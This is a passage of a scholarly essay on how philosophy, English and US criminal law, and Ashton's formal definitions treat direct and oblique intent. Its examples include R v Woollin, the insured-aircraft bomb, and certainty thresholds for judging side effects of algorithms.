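Khaitovich and Özgün develop Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein's 2023 proposal that an intention is an answer to the question of what to do. Beddor and Goldstein model this question, the agent's decision problem, by dividing the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer. Someone deciding how to get to a railway station might have one cell for the bus, one for the tram and one for walking. If the bus and the tram leave from the same stop, she may intend to take one or the other without having decided which, and this intention is a partial answer made up of two cells.

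On the simpler version of the theory, an agent intends an outcome if it holds in all the agent's chosen worlds and is a complete or partial answer to the decision problem. Suppose the patient is deciding whether to have the filling. Pain isn't an answer to that question, because she is in pain in some of the worlds where she stays at home and not in others. So she doesn't intend the pain, although it occurs in all her chosen worlds.

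The theory gives a worse result for the pain of this filling. If the model contains no painless fillings, that pain occurs in exactly the worlds where she has the filling. The two outcomes are therefore the same cell, and the theory implies that she intends both.

Beddor and Goldstein's second version also takes into account what a statement is about. It can distinguish having the filling from having the filling with or without pain, since only the longer statement is about pain. But it treats the subject of a simple statement as just the division between worlds where the statement is true and worlds where it is false, so two simple statements that are true in the same worlds have the same subject. An agent then can't intend one without intending the other.

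Khaitovich and Özgün add an example in which the agent is not thinking about part of what it does. A customer asks a ticket clerk for train (2;13), and the clerk looks for that number in a pile of 48 tickets. The clerk knows the number means platform 2 at 13:00, but is only trying to find the right ticket. Dividing the worlds by which ticket the customer gets also divides them by platform and time. On Beddor and Goldstein's theory, the clerk therefore intends the customer to have a ticket for a train that leaves from platform 2 at 13:00.

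Khaitovich and Özgün respond by no longer building decision problems out of worlds. Their models contain a stock of problems with no internal structure, and a function that lists, for each simple statement, the problems that making it true would help to solve. An agent intends a statement if it meets two conditions:

- The statement is true in all the worlds the agent has chosen.
- Making the statement true would at least partly solve the problem the agent is working on.

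Further rules extend the function to longer statements. A statement and its negation bear on the same problems, since each settles whether the statement is true. A statement made of two parts joined by "and" or "or" bears on a problem only if both parts do. Problems can also combine into larger ones, and anything that helps solve one of the smaller problems helps solve the larger one.

A single possible world is enough for the paper's proof that all four closure principles fail. In that world, the patient has the filling and feels its pain, so the two outcomes trivially go together. The filling helps with one problem and the pain with another. If the patient is working only on the first problem, she intends the filling but not the pain. Logicians call a system hyperintensional if it can distinguish between statements that are true in exactly the same worlds, which is where the paper gets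 its title.

Some rules still hold: an agent can't intend both a thing and its opposite, and it intends two things together exactly when it intends each of them. The second rule is contentious because it conflicts with Chisholm's view that the hunter intends the deaths of the stag and the king together without intending the king's. A restricted closure rule also holds: if an agent intends *A*, *A* necessarily brings *B*, and *B* bears on the agent's decision problem, then the agent intends *B*.

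The restricted rule gives a bad result for conscientious agents. Suppose the patient dreads the pain, looks for a dentist who offers anesthetic, finds none and goes anyway. Avoiding pain was part of her problem. Since a statement and its negation bear on the same problems, being in pain bears on it too, so under the rule she intends the pain, while a patient who never thought about it does not. Likewise, Strategic Bomber, who agonized over the children next to the munitions plant, would count as intending their deaths, while a callous bomber who ignored them would not.

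Khaitovich and Özgün could reply that the pain is a drawback of solving the patient's problem and not part of the problem. The function can be set up that way, but to know that this setup is right, a modeler would already have to know that the patient doesn't intend the pain.

### What utilities add

The counterfactual test handles the worried patient easily. Suppose the filling is worth 50 to her and the pain −10, so that going to the dentist is worth 40 and staying at home is worth 0. If she were guaranteed the filling either way, staying at home would be worth 50, and she would stay. If she were guaranteed the pain either way, staying at home would be worth −10, and she would still go. So she intends the filling but not the pain. This result doesn't depend on whether she ever hears of anesthetics or how long she worried.

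Unlike any of the logics, the utilities directly record how much the patient values the filling and how much she minds the pain. This is why the counterfactual definitions don't imply that an agent intends every consequence it knows about. They can also separate outcomes that the agent knows will always occur together, provided the model can represent one without the other.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework also simplifies one of Khaitovich and Özgün's examples. A man with a dental disease is certain to lose his teeth without treatment and has an even chance of keeping them with it. Khaitovich and Özgün say that he intends to save his teeth with a 50 percent chance but does not intend to lose them with a 50 percent chance, although these are equivalent. The framework treats whether he keeps his teeth as the outcome and the chance as the probability of each result. He intends to keep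 them because that is the better result, so the framework does not need to distinguish between two equivalent statements.

The tax example takes more care. If the citizen were safe from punishment anyway, she would stop paying, so she intends to stay out of trouble. To test whether she intends to fund the ceremonies, we have to imagine that the monarch spends her taxes on them although she hasn't paid any, which is a contradiction. The modeler needs a variable that can change independently of her payment, such as whether the monarch spends an equal sum on ceremonies. She would still pay if that were guaranteed. The pain of the filling needs similar treatment, perhaps as an equally bad pain that the patient could feel at home.

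Closure under equivalence returns when two outcomes share a variable. If the clerk's model has a single variable for which ticket the customer gets, any intention about the train number is also an intention about the platform and the time. If the model has separate variables and the clerk cares only about the number, the test gives the answer Khaitovich and Özgün want. The result therefore depends on the modeler's choice of variables, as it did for the trolley on the looped track. The modeler has no such choice when two outcomes are logically equivalent, because no model can change one without changing the other. That limitation is probably harmless for assigning responsibility, since both descriptions refer to the same harm.

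The restricted closure rule has one advantage over Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test. Their student studied to get good grades and the job that would follow, but unless the modeler added another variable, the test implied that she did not intend to get the job. Under the restricted rule she does intend it, as long as finding a job is part of her problem. However, the logic treats her job and the worried patient's pain alike, since each is a known consequence of something the agent intends and something the agent has thought hard about. The student wants the job and the patient dreads the pain, but a logic without utilities cannot represent that difference.

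## R v Woollin: direct and oblique intent in criminal law

A jury has to decide what a defendant intended without knowing his utilities. English judges usually leave jurors to their common sense, but this is little help when the defendant knew he would cause a harm that he was not trying to cause. The leading authority on such cases is *R v Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

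Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the child's skull and killing him. In England and Wales, an unlawful killing is murder only if the killer intended to kill or to cause really serious injury, and murder carries a mandatory life sentence. The prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to kill or seriously injure his son. He could still be guilty of murder if he had intended serious injury without wanting it, so the case depended on what "intended" meant.

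The trial judge first told the jury that they could not infer an intention to cause serious harm unless such harm was virtually certain and Woollin realized this. The next day, he told them that they could find this intention if Woollin must have realized that there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jury convicted him of murder.

The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction because it thought the judge had to mention virtual certainty only when the defendant's actions and their consequences were the only evidence of intent. The House of Lords disagreed and substituted a conviction for manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, saw no basis in principle for a test that varied with the available evidence. By mentioning a substantial risk, the trial judge had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and therefore between murder and manslaughter. His correct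 statement of the law the day before did not correct the error, because a jury cannot tell which of two statements of the law is right.

The Lords approved a direction that Lord Lane had written for an earlier case, changing only "infer" to "find". Judges use it in the rare cases where it is not enough to ask the jury whether the defendant intended to kill or seriously injure. The judge tells jurors that they may not find intention unless they are sure both that the defendant's actions made death or serious injury "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" and that he realized this.

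### From high probability to virtual certainty

English judges took some time to settle on this test. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman set fire to the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. The Lords upheld her murder conviction by three to two, but the three disagreed about whether she had to foresee death or serious injury as highly probable, probable or only a serious risk. In *Moloney* (1985), the Lords narrowed the test to something like moral certainty, but gave judges the confusing advice to ask whether the harm was a "natural consequence" of the act. That advice caused trouble a year later, at the trial of two striking miners who had pushed a concrete block off a bridge onto a taxi. Lord Lane then wrote the virtual-certainty direction for *Nedrick* (1986), another case of a fatal house fire.

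Lord Steyn accepted that, with such a high threshold, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team may escape a murder conviction, because the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. He thought this tolerable because a judge can still impose a life sentence for manslaughter. Lord Hope added that some such terrorists might be guilty of murder anyway, if they aimed at a class of potential victims that included the people trying to dispose of the bomb.

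### Intention, or only evidence of it?

Under the *Woollin* direction, jurors may not find intention unless the defendant foresaw that the result was virtually certain, but the wording does not require them to find intention when they are sure of that foresight. Lord Steyn seems to have thought that they should, since he described the effect of the direction as being that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". Yet he kept Lord Lane's negative wording and said that judges could always tell jurors that the decision was theirs on all the evidence.

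The ambiguity is older than *Woollin*. In a commentary also titled *Woollin*, C. G. Hall reads *Moloney* as treating foresight only as evidence of intention, except that results foreseen as morally certain count as intended.

The Court of Appeal had to choose between the two readings in 2003. Yule, in *R v Matthews and Alleyne (2003)*, recounts that the defendants threw Jonathan Coles off a bridge into a river, where he drowned. The trial judge told the jury that they must find an intention to kill if the defendants had appreciated that his death was virtually certain. The Court of Appeal held that this was wrong, because the *Woollin* direction is a rule of evidence and does not define intention. But it upheld the murder convictions and remarked that there is very little to choose between a rule of evidence and a rule of law once the test is virtual certainty.

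If foresight is only evidence, it is unclear what it is evidence of. A defendant's certainty that someone will die is poor evidence that he is aiming at the death, since Strategic Bomber is as certain of the children's deaths as Terror Bomber. According to a summary by the LCCSA (2004), an association of London criminal solicitors, the Court of Appeal later held in *R v MD* that the direction exists to help the prosecution when someone causes a virtually certain death without the purpose of killing or seriously injuring anyone. So if a jury is sure of the foresight but still declines to find intention, that is probably because it doesn't think the defendant deserves to be called a murderer, not because it doubts what his purpose was.

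The Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) reports that the criminal law scholars Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth both object to leaving juries this choice without telling them when to exercise it. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, had defended such discretion in 2006 as "the price of avoiding complexity". Avoiding complexity is a reasonable justification for leaving discretion in a jury direction but not in a definition, because two people could do the same thing with the same foresight and only one be convicted of murder, without either jury making a mistake.

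No later decision seems to have settled whether foresight of a virtually certain result is intention or only evidence of it. In *James Miller v The King* (2023), the Privy Council heard an appeal from the Bahamas by a bank robber convicted of trying to murder a police officer. The Bahamian penal code treats a belief that a result will "probably" follow as intention. The judges thought this was in tension with *Nedrick* and *Woollin*, which required the defendant to appreciate that the result was virtually certain. They did not need to settle the question because the robber's defense was that he was not the gunman, so a simple direction about whether the gunman intended to kill would have been enough.

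According to No5's *Privy Council allows appeal against murder conviction in The Bahamas* (2024), the same court later overturned a conviction partly because the trial judge's direction reflected an old error of "equating foresight with intention". Courts had made that error in joint enterprise cases, convicting people who foresaw that a companion might commit a further crime. Foreseeing a possibility is much weaker than foreseeing a certainty, so the correction doesn't decide the point either.

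The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) proposes to divide murder into two degrees. Only killers who intended to kill would commit first-degree murder and receive the mandatory life sentence, while those who intended serious injury would commit second-degree murder. Someone who killed as a certain side effect would then face a mandatory or a discretionary life sentence, depending partly on whether knowing that a person will die counts as intending to kill. The final recommendations are due in 2028, according to the Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026).

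### What would happen if the plan succeeded

The Law Commission had earlier tried to define intention in its draft criminal code of 1989. The definition covered any result that a person acts in order to bring about, and any that he is aware "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This wording leaves out some defendants whose plans might fail. Suppose that Louis's bomb, meant for his cousin Rufus, has only a one-in-four chance of going off, and that Louis is indifferent to Sibella, who is at the same table. Sibella will probably survive, so Louis is not aware that she will die.

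Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes the Law Commission's 1993 replacement for this wording. Under the new wording, a person also intends a side effect if he knows that achieving his purpose would bring it about "in the ordinary course of events". Sibella will die if Louis succeeds in killing Rufus, so under the new wording he intends her death.

Ashton explains the change by saying that a defendant's chance of achieving his aim should not affect whether he intends the side effects of achieving it. This seems right, because Louis intends to kill Rufus even if his detonator is unreliable, and it would be odd if that unreliability meant he did not obliquely intend to kill Sibella. The Law Commission's example is a bomb on an insured aircraft.

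But the formula also leaves out some people whom the *Woollin* direction covers. A man might try to shoot the padlock off a gate with a crowd behind it. He has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the lock, which would stop the bullet, and he knows that any miss will kill someone. He is virtually certain to kill, but nobody would die if he succeeded in his purpose.

| Side effect | Chance that it happens | Chance if the plan succeeds | *Woollin* direction | 1993 formula |
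| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sibella's death, reliable bomb | 100% | 100% | Jury may find intention | Intended |
| Sibella's death, unreliable bomb | 25% | 100% | Jury may not find intention | Intended |
| A death in the crowd | 99.9% | 0% | Jury may find intention | Not intended |

The Law Commission's *A New Homicide Act for England and Wales?* (2005) considers whether the 1993 formula is too narrow, and one of the two models it offers for consultation goes back to the 1989 wording. Duff's simpler solution, borrowed from the criminal lawyer J. C. Smith, is to accept either kind of certainty. On his view, a terrorist kills intentionally if she is sure that her bomb will cause death, or sure that it will do so if it explodes as she intends. This gives the right answer in all three rows.

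None of these definitions became law. In 2006, the Law Commission recommended keeping the courts' approach, under which a jury "may" find intention if the defendant thought the result virtually certain. Its version at least dropped the requirement that the result actually be virtually certain, which had made guilt depend on more than the defendant's state of mind. The condition about success returned in a 2015 consultation, under which a jury could find intention if the defendant realized that the result was certain provided he did what he was "set upon doing". Ashton lists this as a definition of direct intent, but the wording also covers side effects.

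### The man who bribed a mayor

Judges do not need the *Woollin* direction when the harm is a means to the defendant's end. Ashton cites *Smith* (1960), in which a man offered a mayor a bribe, hoping to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt a public official, which was the crime, even though he was trying to do good. He needed the mayor to enter into a corrupt bargain so that he could expose it.

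The counterfactual test gives the same result. If the mayor had been certain to make the same bargain anyway, with the same evidence of it, Smith would not have needed to offer him money. Smith therefore intended the bargain, and his wish to expose it was only a further motive. The same reasoning applies to Bentham's Tyrrel, who kills the king in order to rob him.

A person can intend a means without welcoming it. In *Mohan* (1976), the Court of Appeal described intention as a decision to bring about the offense, as far as the accused can, whether or not he desired that consequence. Someone who hates violence but shoots a guard to get into a vault has made such a decision. If he instead shoots at the vault door, knowing that the bullet will pass through and kill a guard behind it, he has not decided to kill the guard as a means of getting in, and the prosecution would have to rely on oblique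 intent.

Courts can therefore often avoid the problem of closeness. Duff imagines a man who decapitates Pat to test a new guillotine and insists that he did not intend to kill her. The philosophical question of whether death is part of decapitation or a separate effect hardly matters to a jury, because he knew that she was certain to die. The same applies to Foot's cavers, who claimed that they only wanted to blow the fat man into small pieces. The problem returns when an offense requires purpose, not just knowledge.

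### Purpose and knowledge in the Model Penal Code

The US Model Penal Code, which many states have adapted, names the two states of mind separately. As Ashton sets out, a person acts purposely with respect to a result if it is his "conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. The counterfactual test is roughly a test of purpose, and knowledge requires a separate test of what the agent expected.

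Under the Code, a killing can be murder if the killer acted either purposely or knowingly, so an American court that applies it need not ask whether foresight of a certain death counts as intention. But the Code's definition of knowledge has the same weakness as the Law Commission's 1989 draft. If Louis uses an unreliable bomb, he is not practically certain that he will kill Sibella, so he does not kill her knowingly even if it goes off.

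Arson is different, because the Code requires that a person start the fire with the purpose of destroying someone else's building, or of destroying any property to collect the insurance. Bob, who burned his garage for the insurance money, is guilty of arson whatever happens to Alice's car. Suppose instead that he has no insurance and burns the garage to clear the site, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's barn. If the barn were certain to burn down anyway, he would still want his garage gone, so destroying the barn is not his purpose. He is guilty only of reckless burning, which carries an ordinary maximum of five years in prison, compared with ten for arson. If he had started the same fire to destroy the barn, he would be guilty of arson.

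The difference can also decide whether someone is guilty of another person's crime. Duff writes that under English law, a gunsmith who sells a gun to a man he knows will use it in a crime is guilty of aiding that crime, even if he wants only the profit. Under the Code, an accomplice must act with "the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offense. The gunsmith has no such purpose, because he would be just as happy to sell the gun to a man who never used it.

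International criminal law is closer to the Law Commission's 1989 draft. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Such awareness is intent by definition, so the court does not have the choice that English juries have had since *Matthews and Alleyne* about whether to find intent from it.

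### Should known side effects count as intended?

Glanville Williams, probably the best-known defender of the wide definition among English lawyers, saw no real difference between willing a result and willing something one knows will make it inevitable. Like Sidgwick, he thought that a person who goes ahead in full knowledge has chosen the result. Another argument for his view is practical. If only purpose counted, a killer could avoid a murder conviction by claiming that the death was only a side effect of another aim, and the prosecution would have to prove that he was lying.

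The case of Steane, a British actor living in Germany, is awkward for this view. He broadcast for the Nazis during the war after they threatened to send his wife and children to a concentration camp. An English court convicted him of acting with intent to assist the enemy, but the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction in 1947 because he might have acted only to save his family. He must have known his broadcasts were useful to the Germans, so the appeal court seems to have been using "intent" in the narrow sense. Williams thought Steane should have relied on duress, the defense for people who commit crimes under threat.

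Duress better describes what excused Steane, but it doesn't answer the general objection, because some people who knowingly cause bad results are under no threat and still seem to have done nothing wrong. Duff's example is an examiner who fails a bad thesis knowing that this will end the student's career. She could say that her only duty is to judge the thesis. Duff thinks that whether she ends the career intentionally depends on whether she is right. If examiners ought to consider students' careers, she does it intentionally and must justify it.

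Duff applies the same reasoning to a doctor who prescribes contraceptives to a girl of fifteen, knowing that this will make it easier for someone to commit the offense of having sex with her. A shopkeeper who sold them with the same knowledge might be guilty of aiding that offense. The doctor can reply that her responsibility is to her patient's health. The law settles most disputes about such responsibilities in how it defines offenses.

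Duff's account helps explain why a jury might be sure that a defendant foresaw a result and still not find that they intended it, for example when the defendant is a rescuer. But it makes the classification depend on a prior judgment about responsibility. A formal version would need a list of the harms that each agent must consider, which, like Quinn's list of rights, would have to come from outside the causal model.

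A. P. Simester also defends a moral difference between intention and foresight. One reason to preserve it is that people could hardly live without causing harm they expect. A baker who opens a shop across the street from a failing rival may know that he is virtually certain to put him out of business. If the law treated this like setting out to ruin him, much ordinary competition would look malicious. Williams could fairly answer that bankrupting a rival, unlike killing, is not a crime, so the example doesn't show that the distinction should matter in murder.

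Tadros has the best proposal, which is to give intention its narrow, ordinary meaning and separately define other states of mind that are enough for murder. Courts could still punish Louis for killing Sibella without pretending that he was trying to kill her. Legislators could also require purpose for arson but accept knowledge for murder, as the Model Penal Code does.

Separating direct from oblique intent would allow different rules for different parts of the same offense. Duff thinks that a killer should be guilty of murder if he aims at the death or is certain of it, and otherwise only if he acts in order to cause serious injury. Under that rule, Woollin would not have been guilty of murder even if he had known that he was virtually certain to fracture his son's skull, unless he had also known that the child would die.

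## A bomb on an insured aircraft: counting near-certain side effects as intended

The Law Commission's example of oblique intent is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the people on board are virtually certain to die if it explodes. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton uses a causal model of this example to show that the counterfactual test doesn't count the deaths as intended, then adds a separate definition that counts them as obliquely intended. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton argues that such a definition is useful for software because an algorithm with a narrow goal and little common sense is more likely to do criminal harm as a side effect than to aim at it.

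In the model, the owner of a plane can either plant a bomb on it or go shopping. If he plants the bomb, the plane explodes in midair, everyone on board dies and the insurer pays. The payout is worth 100 to him, shopping is worth 1, and the deaths are worth *k*, a negative number. Bombing is worth 100 + *k*, so he prefers it to shopping only if *k* is above −99. Suppose *k* is −20, so that bombing is worth 80.

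| What is guaranteed if he goes shopping | Value of shopping | At least 80? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | No |
| The payout | 101 | Yes |
| The explosion | 81 | Yes |
| The deaths | −19 | No |
| The payout and the deaths | 81 | Yes, but the payout is enough |

The payout and the explosion each pass the test alone. A guaranteed explosion brings the deaths as well as the payout, but the owner still comes out 1 ahead because he also gets to go shopping. The same is true if the bomb is guaranteed to be on the plane. The deaths pass only when combined with an outcome that passes without them, so the minimality condition excludes them. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's original definition, the owner therefore intends to plant the bomb, blow up the plane and collect the money, but not to kill anyone. The result is the same for any *k* between −99 and 0.

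The result does depend on how the owner values a payout without an explosion, which Ashton calls an impossible situation. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him if the plane has exploded and nothing otherwise. If only the payout is guaranteed, shopping is now worth 1, but if the explosion is guaranteed, shopping is still worth 81. The explosion passes the test for intention and the payout doesn't, so the owner counts as intending to blow up his plane but not to collect the insurance. The same problem arose with the student who wanted a job, because guaranteeing her grades was enough to get her the job as well.

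### A wording that makes the deaths intended

Ashton's restatement of the minimality condition would undo his own result. It compares a set only with smaller sets that still contain the outcome in question. The payout and the deaths together make shopping worth 81, so the pair passes. The only smaller set that still contains the deaths is the deaths alone, which fails because it makes shopping worth −19. On this wording, the pair is minimal and the owner intends to affect whether the passengers die. Since the bomb is certain to kill them, he intends their deaths.

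The result would be even stranger if the passengers had any chance of surviving. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent who intends to affect a variable intends the best value that the variable could take. The owner would rather the passengers lived, so even if the explosion had a 99 percent chance of killing them, he would count as intending their survival. Ashton evidently had the original wording in mind, because he concludes that the owner does not directly intend the deaths.

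### Two kinds of near-certainty

Ashton's Definition 5 applies to an agent that does *a* and intends some outcome *g* by doing it. The agent obliquely intends a separate outcome *e* if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The probability of *e*, if the agent does *a*, is greater than *C*.
- The probability of *e*, if the agent does *a* and *g* occurs, is greater than *C*.

*C* is the certainty threshold, a number between 0 and 1 that someone has to choose. The probabilities are the agent's own. The first clause adds up the probabilities of all the settings in which *e* would happen if the agent did *a*. The second measures how often *e* happens among the settings in which the plan succeeds.

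With a reliable bomb, both probabilities are 1. Ashton then considers a bomb with only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, so the probability of the deaths is 0.015, too low to meet any sensible threshold. But the insurer pays only if the plane explodes, and in that case everyone dies. The second probability is therefore 0.015 divided by 0.015, or 1, and the owner obliquely intends the deaths whatever the value of *C*.

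Planting a bomb this poor is worth 1.5 percent of 80, or 1.2, which is slightly more than the 1 he gets from shopping. If the deaths counted as −40 instead of −20, planting it would be worth 0.9 and he would go shopping.

The first clause is closer to the *Woollin* direction, and the second follows the Law Commission's 1993 formula about what would happen if the plan succeeded. Accepting either clause as sufficient has the same effect as Duff's proposal, covering both the unreliable bomb and the man who shoots at a padlock with a crowd behind it.

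Ashton also gives a version for influence diagrams, with the same two clauses. As written, its first clause multiplies the probabilities along one route to the side effect and does not add up the routes. If a reliable bomb were equally likely to explode over land and over sea, each route would have a probability of 0.5, so the deaths would not meet a threshold of 0.95 even though they were certain. His explanation of the clause suggests that he meant the total probability across routes.

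Definition 5 translates a less technical definition in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, where Ashton lists twelve requirements drawn mostly from criminal law. The agent must be aware of the outcome, have a choice, act, and foresee that the act could cause the outcome. The outcome need not be likely, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. The outcome also need not happen. Necessary means count as intended, and almost certain side effects can count as obliquely intended. Plans for the future count only if the agent is committed to them. We must judge all this by what the agent believed when it acted. The agent's action must also be a cause of the outcome.

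Two more cases illustrate some of these requirements. In one, the unreliable bomb turns out to be a dud. In the other, the police have sold the owner a fake that could never have exploded, although he thinks it might. Ashton holds that the owner obliquely intends the deaths in both cases. Definition 5 gives the same result, because it uses the probabilities the owner assigned when he planted the bomb.

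### What the definition needs to know

Definition 5 does not mention utilities, which Ashton sees as a practical advantage because nobody may know an agent's utility function. This is an advantage for the first clause, which requires only that the agent was trying to achieve something. But the second clause requires us to know what the agent was trying to achieve. If a prosecutor can't show that the owner wanted the plane to explode or the insurer to pay, there is no plan whose success we can assume, only a 1.5 percent chance of killing people. So the definition needs an account of direct intent in exactly the case that the second clause was added to cover, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account requires utilities.

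Under an early version of Ashton's legal definitions, an agent implicitly aims at a result if it had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause that result. Ashton defends this with the example of someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. But the owner also knows that going shopping is less likely to kill the passengers than planting a bomb, so by this test he implicitly aims at their deaths, which makes the category of oblique intent redundant.

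The second clause also ignores how unlikely the plan is to succeed. Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket and counts as intending to win. She is sure that if she wins, she will leave her job and the small firm she works for will collapse. By the second clause, she obliquely intends the collapse as soon as she buys the ticket, even if her chance of winning is one in ten million. This would rarely matter in court, because letting a firm collapse isn't a crime. It would matter more for an AI agent instructed never to do anything by which it would obliquely intend a serious harm, because the agent would have to treat a one-in-ten-million chance of success as if success were certain.

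### Shopping, survival and the weather

For the reliable bomb, Ashton lists four outcomes that satisfy the first clause: the bomb is on the plane, the plane explodes, the owner does not go shopping, and *D* = 0. In his model, *D* is 1 if everyone on board dies, so *D* = 0 would mean that someone survives, even though the bomb is certain to kill them all. The 0 is almost certainly a misprint for 1, the value in his next example.

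The first two items on the list, the bomb's presence and the explosion, are also puzzling because Ashton has already counted them as directly intended, and he says that an outcome cannot be both directly and obliquely intended. The definition requires only that a side effect be separate from "the intended outcome", which could mean the payout alone or everything the agent intends. The second reading is better because the explosion is a means of getting the money. This reading also fits Ashton's statement that oblique intent concerns the non-essential side effects of an action.

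Ashton admits that it sounds slightly strange to call not going shopping a side effect of planting a bomb, but he doesn't think the strangeness matters much. He is probably right, because missed alternatives are sometimes important. If the owner had been due to drive a sick neighbor to the hospital, we would want to count the missed trip among the foreseen results of his choice.

A more serious problem is that the first clause depends on how likely an outcome is if the agent acts, but not on how likely it would have been otherwise. If the forecast gives a 99 percent chance of rain and *C* is 0.95, the owner counts as obliquely intending the rain. The less technical definition avoids this flaw because it requires the agent's actions to "cause" the side effect, a requirement the probabilistic version omits.

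The unreliable bomb leads to a contradiction. The passengers have a 98.5 percent chance of landing safely, so if *C* is 0.95, the owner obliquely intends their survival by the first clause and their deaths by the second. *D* = 0, which was a misprint in the earlier example, would be correct here.

The second clause has a similar problem. Suppose the insurer will pay only if a storm scatters the wreckage before investigators reach it. Then there is a storm in every setting in which the owner gets his money, so by the second clause he obliquely intends the storm. Setting the payout by hand, instead of looking at the settings in which it occurs, would not help. The payout and the deaths are both effects of the explosion, and neither causes the other, so the chance of death would stay at 1.5 percent and the second clause would no longer cover the case of the unreliable bomb.

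### Does the 2022 procedure repair this?

A later proposal restores the missing causal link. Ashton (2022), in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, objects that AI researchers use "side effect" loosely and that the label implicitly lowers responsibility for a harm. He borrows the medical idea of an effect secondary to the intended one, so identifying a side effect requires knowing the purpose. He first identifies the outcomes a policy is meant to achieve, then the intermediate outcomes they require. Anything else that depends causally on the policy is a side effect. He adds that a side effect need not occur when the intended outcome does.

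In the aircraft example, the procedure sets aside the payout, the explosion and the bomb's presence on the plane, leaving the deaths and the missed shopping trip as side effects. It also excludes the rain and the storm, because they don't depend on what the owner does. But whether the passengers survive does depend on what the owner does, so under this procedure their survival can still count as a side effect of the bomb.

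One could also require that the action make the outcome more likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness already includes such a comparison. The table shows how each requirement would affect Definition 5 when the bomb is unreliable and *C* is 0.95.

| Outcome | Chance if he plants the bomb | Chance if he plants it and the insurer pays | Chance if he goes shopping | Definition 5 | Must also depend on his choice | Must also be likelier if he plants the bomb |
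| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The passengers die | 1.5% | 100% | 0% | Obliquely intended | Obliquely intended | Obliquely intended |
| The passengers survive | 98.5% | 0% | 100% | Obliquely intended | Obliquely intended | Not intended |
| He does not go shopping | 100% | 100% | 0% | Obliquely intended | Obliquely intended | Obliquely intended |
| It rains | 99% | 99% | 99% | Obliquely intended | Not intended | Not intended |

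The last column looks right, but comparing probabilities can excuse too much. Suppose an accomplice will plant a reliable bomb if the owner doesn't, and will then take half the insurance money. Shopping is now worth 50 − 20 + 1 = 31, so the owner plants his own reliable bomb and gets 80. Everyone on board would have died either way, so his bomb doesn't make their deaths more likely. By the added requirement, he does not obliquely intend the deaths, and his degree of blameworthiness for them is zero, even though he killed everyone on board.

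Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper describes a definition of causation, developed by Halpern and Judea Pearl, that could be used to fix this. In the paper's test case, a child named Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken even if she hadn't thrown. But if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. In the same way, if we hold fixed that the accomplice did not plant a bomb, the passengers die only if the owner plants one.

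Definition 5 would therefore be better if it used the probability that the action *causes* the side effect, either overall or in the settings where the plan succeeds. Both the owner with an accomplice and the owner of the unreliable bomb would then obliquely intend the deaths. The owner of the unreliable bomb would not obliquely intend the passengers' survival, and neither owner would intend the weather. This modest change would bring Definition 5 close to Ashton's less technical definition.

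The 2022 procedure does not replace Definition 5, however, because it identifies side effects of any probability. Ashton uses the levels of the Model Penal Code to decide how culpable the agent is for them, and the Code's definition of knowledge does not cover deaths from an unreliable bomb. Unless we add the second clause of Definition 5, the owner of the unreliable bomb was at most reckless about the deaths.

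### Who sets the threshold

Ashton gives no value for *C*, and the legal sources describe the required certainty in words that don't settle whether a programmer should set *C* to 0.95 or 0.999. The standard is virtual certainty in English case law and practical certainty in the Model Penal Code. *Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for tracing legal culpability through AI systems, quotes a third standard, under which a person intends consequences known to be "substantially certain".

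The right value of *C* also depends on its use. In a criminal trial, a high threshold protects defendants by reserving the most serious convictions for people who knew what would happen. The same threshold would be dangerous as a limit on what software may do, because an agent that rejected only plans with more than a 95 percent chance of killing someone could accept one with a 94 percent chance. Ashton hopes that developers and courts can both use his definitions, but they should use different values of *C*. Legislators or judges should set the value for convictions. A developer who wants to prevent harm needs a much lower one, and probably different values for different harms.

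Ashton similarly argues, in discussing recklessness, that no single level of risk can separate reasonable from unreasonable behavior, because a 0.5 percent chance of killing someone is more serious than a 0.5 percent chance of breaking a window. Lowering *C* for more serious harms would erase the distinction between oblique intent and recklessness. For legal purposes, it seems better to keep *C* high and fixed, and to treat less likely harms as matters of recklessness or negligence.

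Ashton also notes that automation makes small risks add up. If each run of a program has an independent 0.5 percent chance of killing someone, the chance of at least one death passes 95 percent after about 600 runs and 99 percent after about 1,000. No single run comes near the threshold, but if the action is the decision to deploy the program for a year, a death is almost certain and the first clause applies. Definition 5 doesn't specify whether the action is a single run or the deployment. Treating deployment as the action would count deaths as intended when a company knowingly sold a lethal product, but also when anyone operated a large enough fleet of ambulances.

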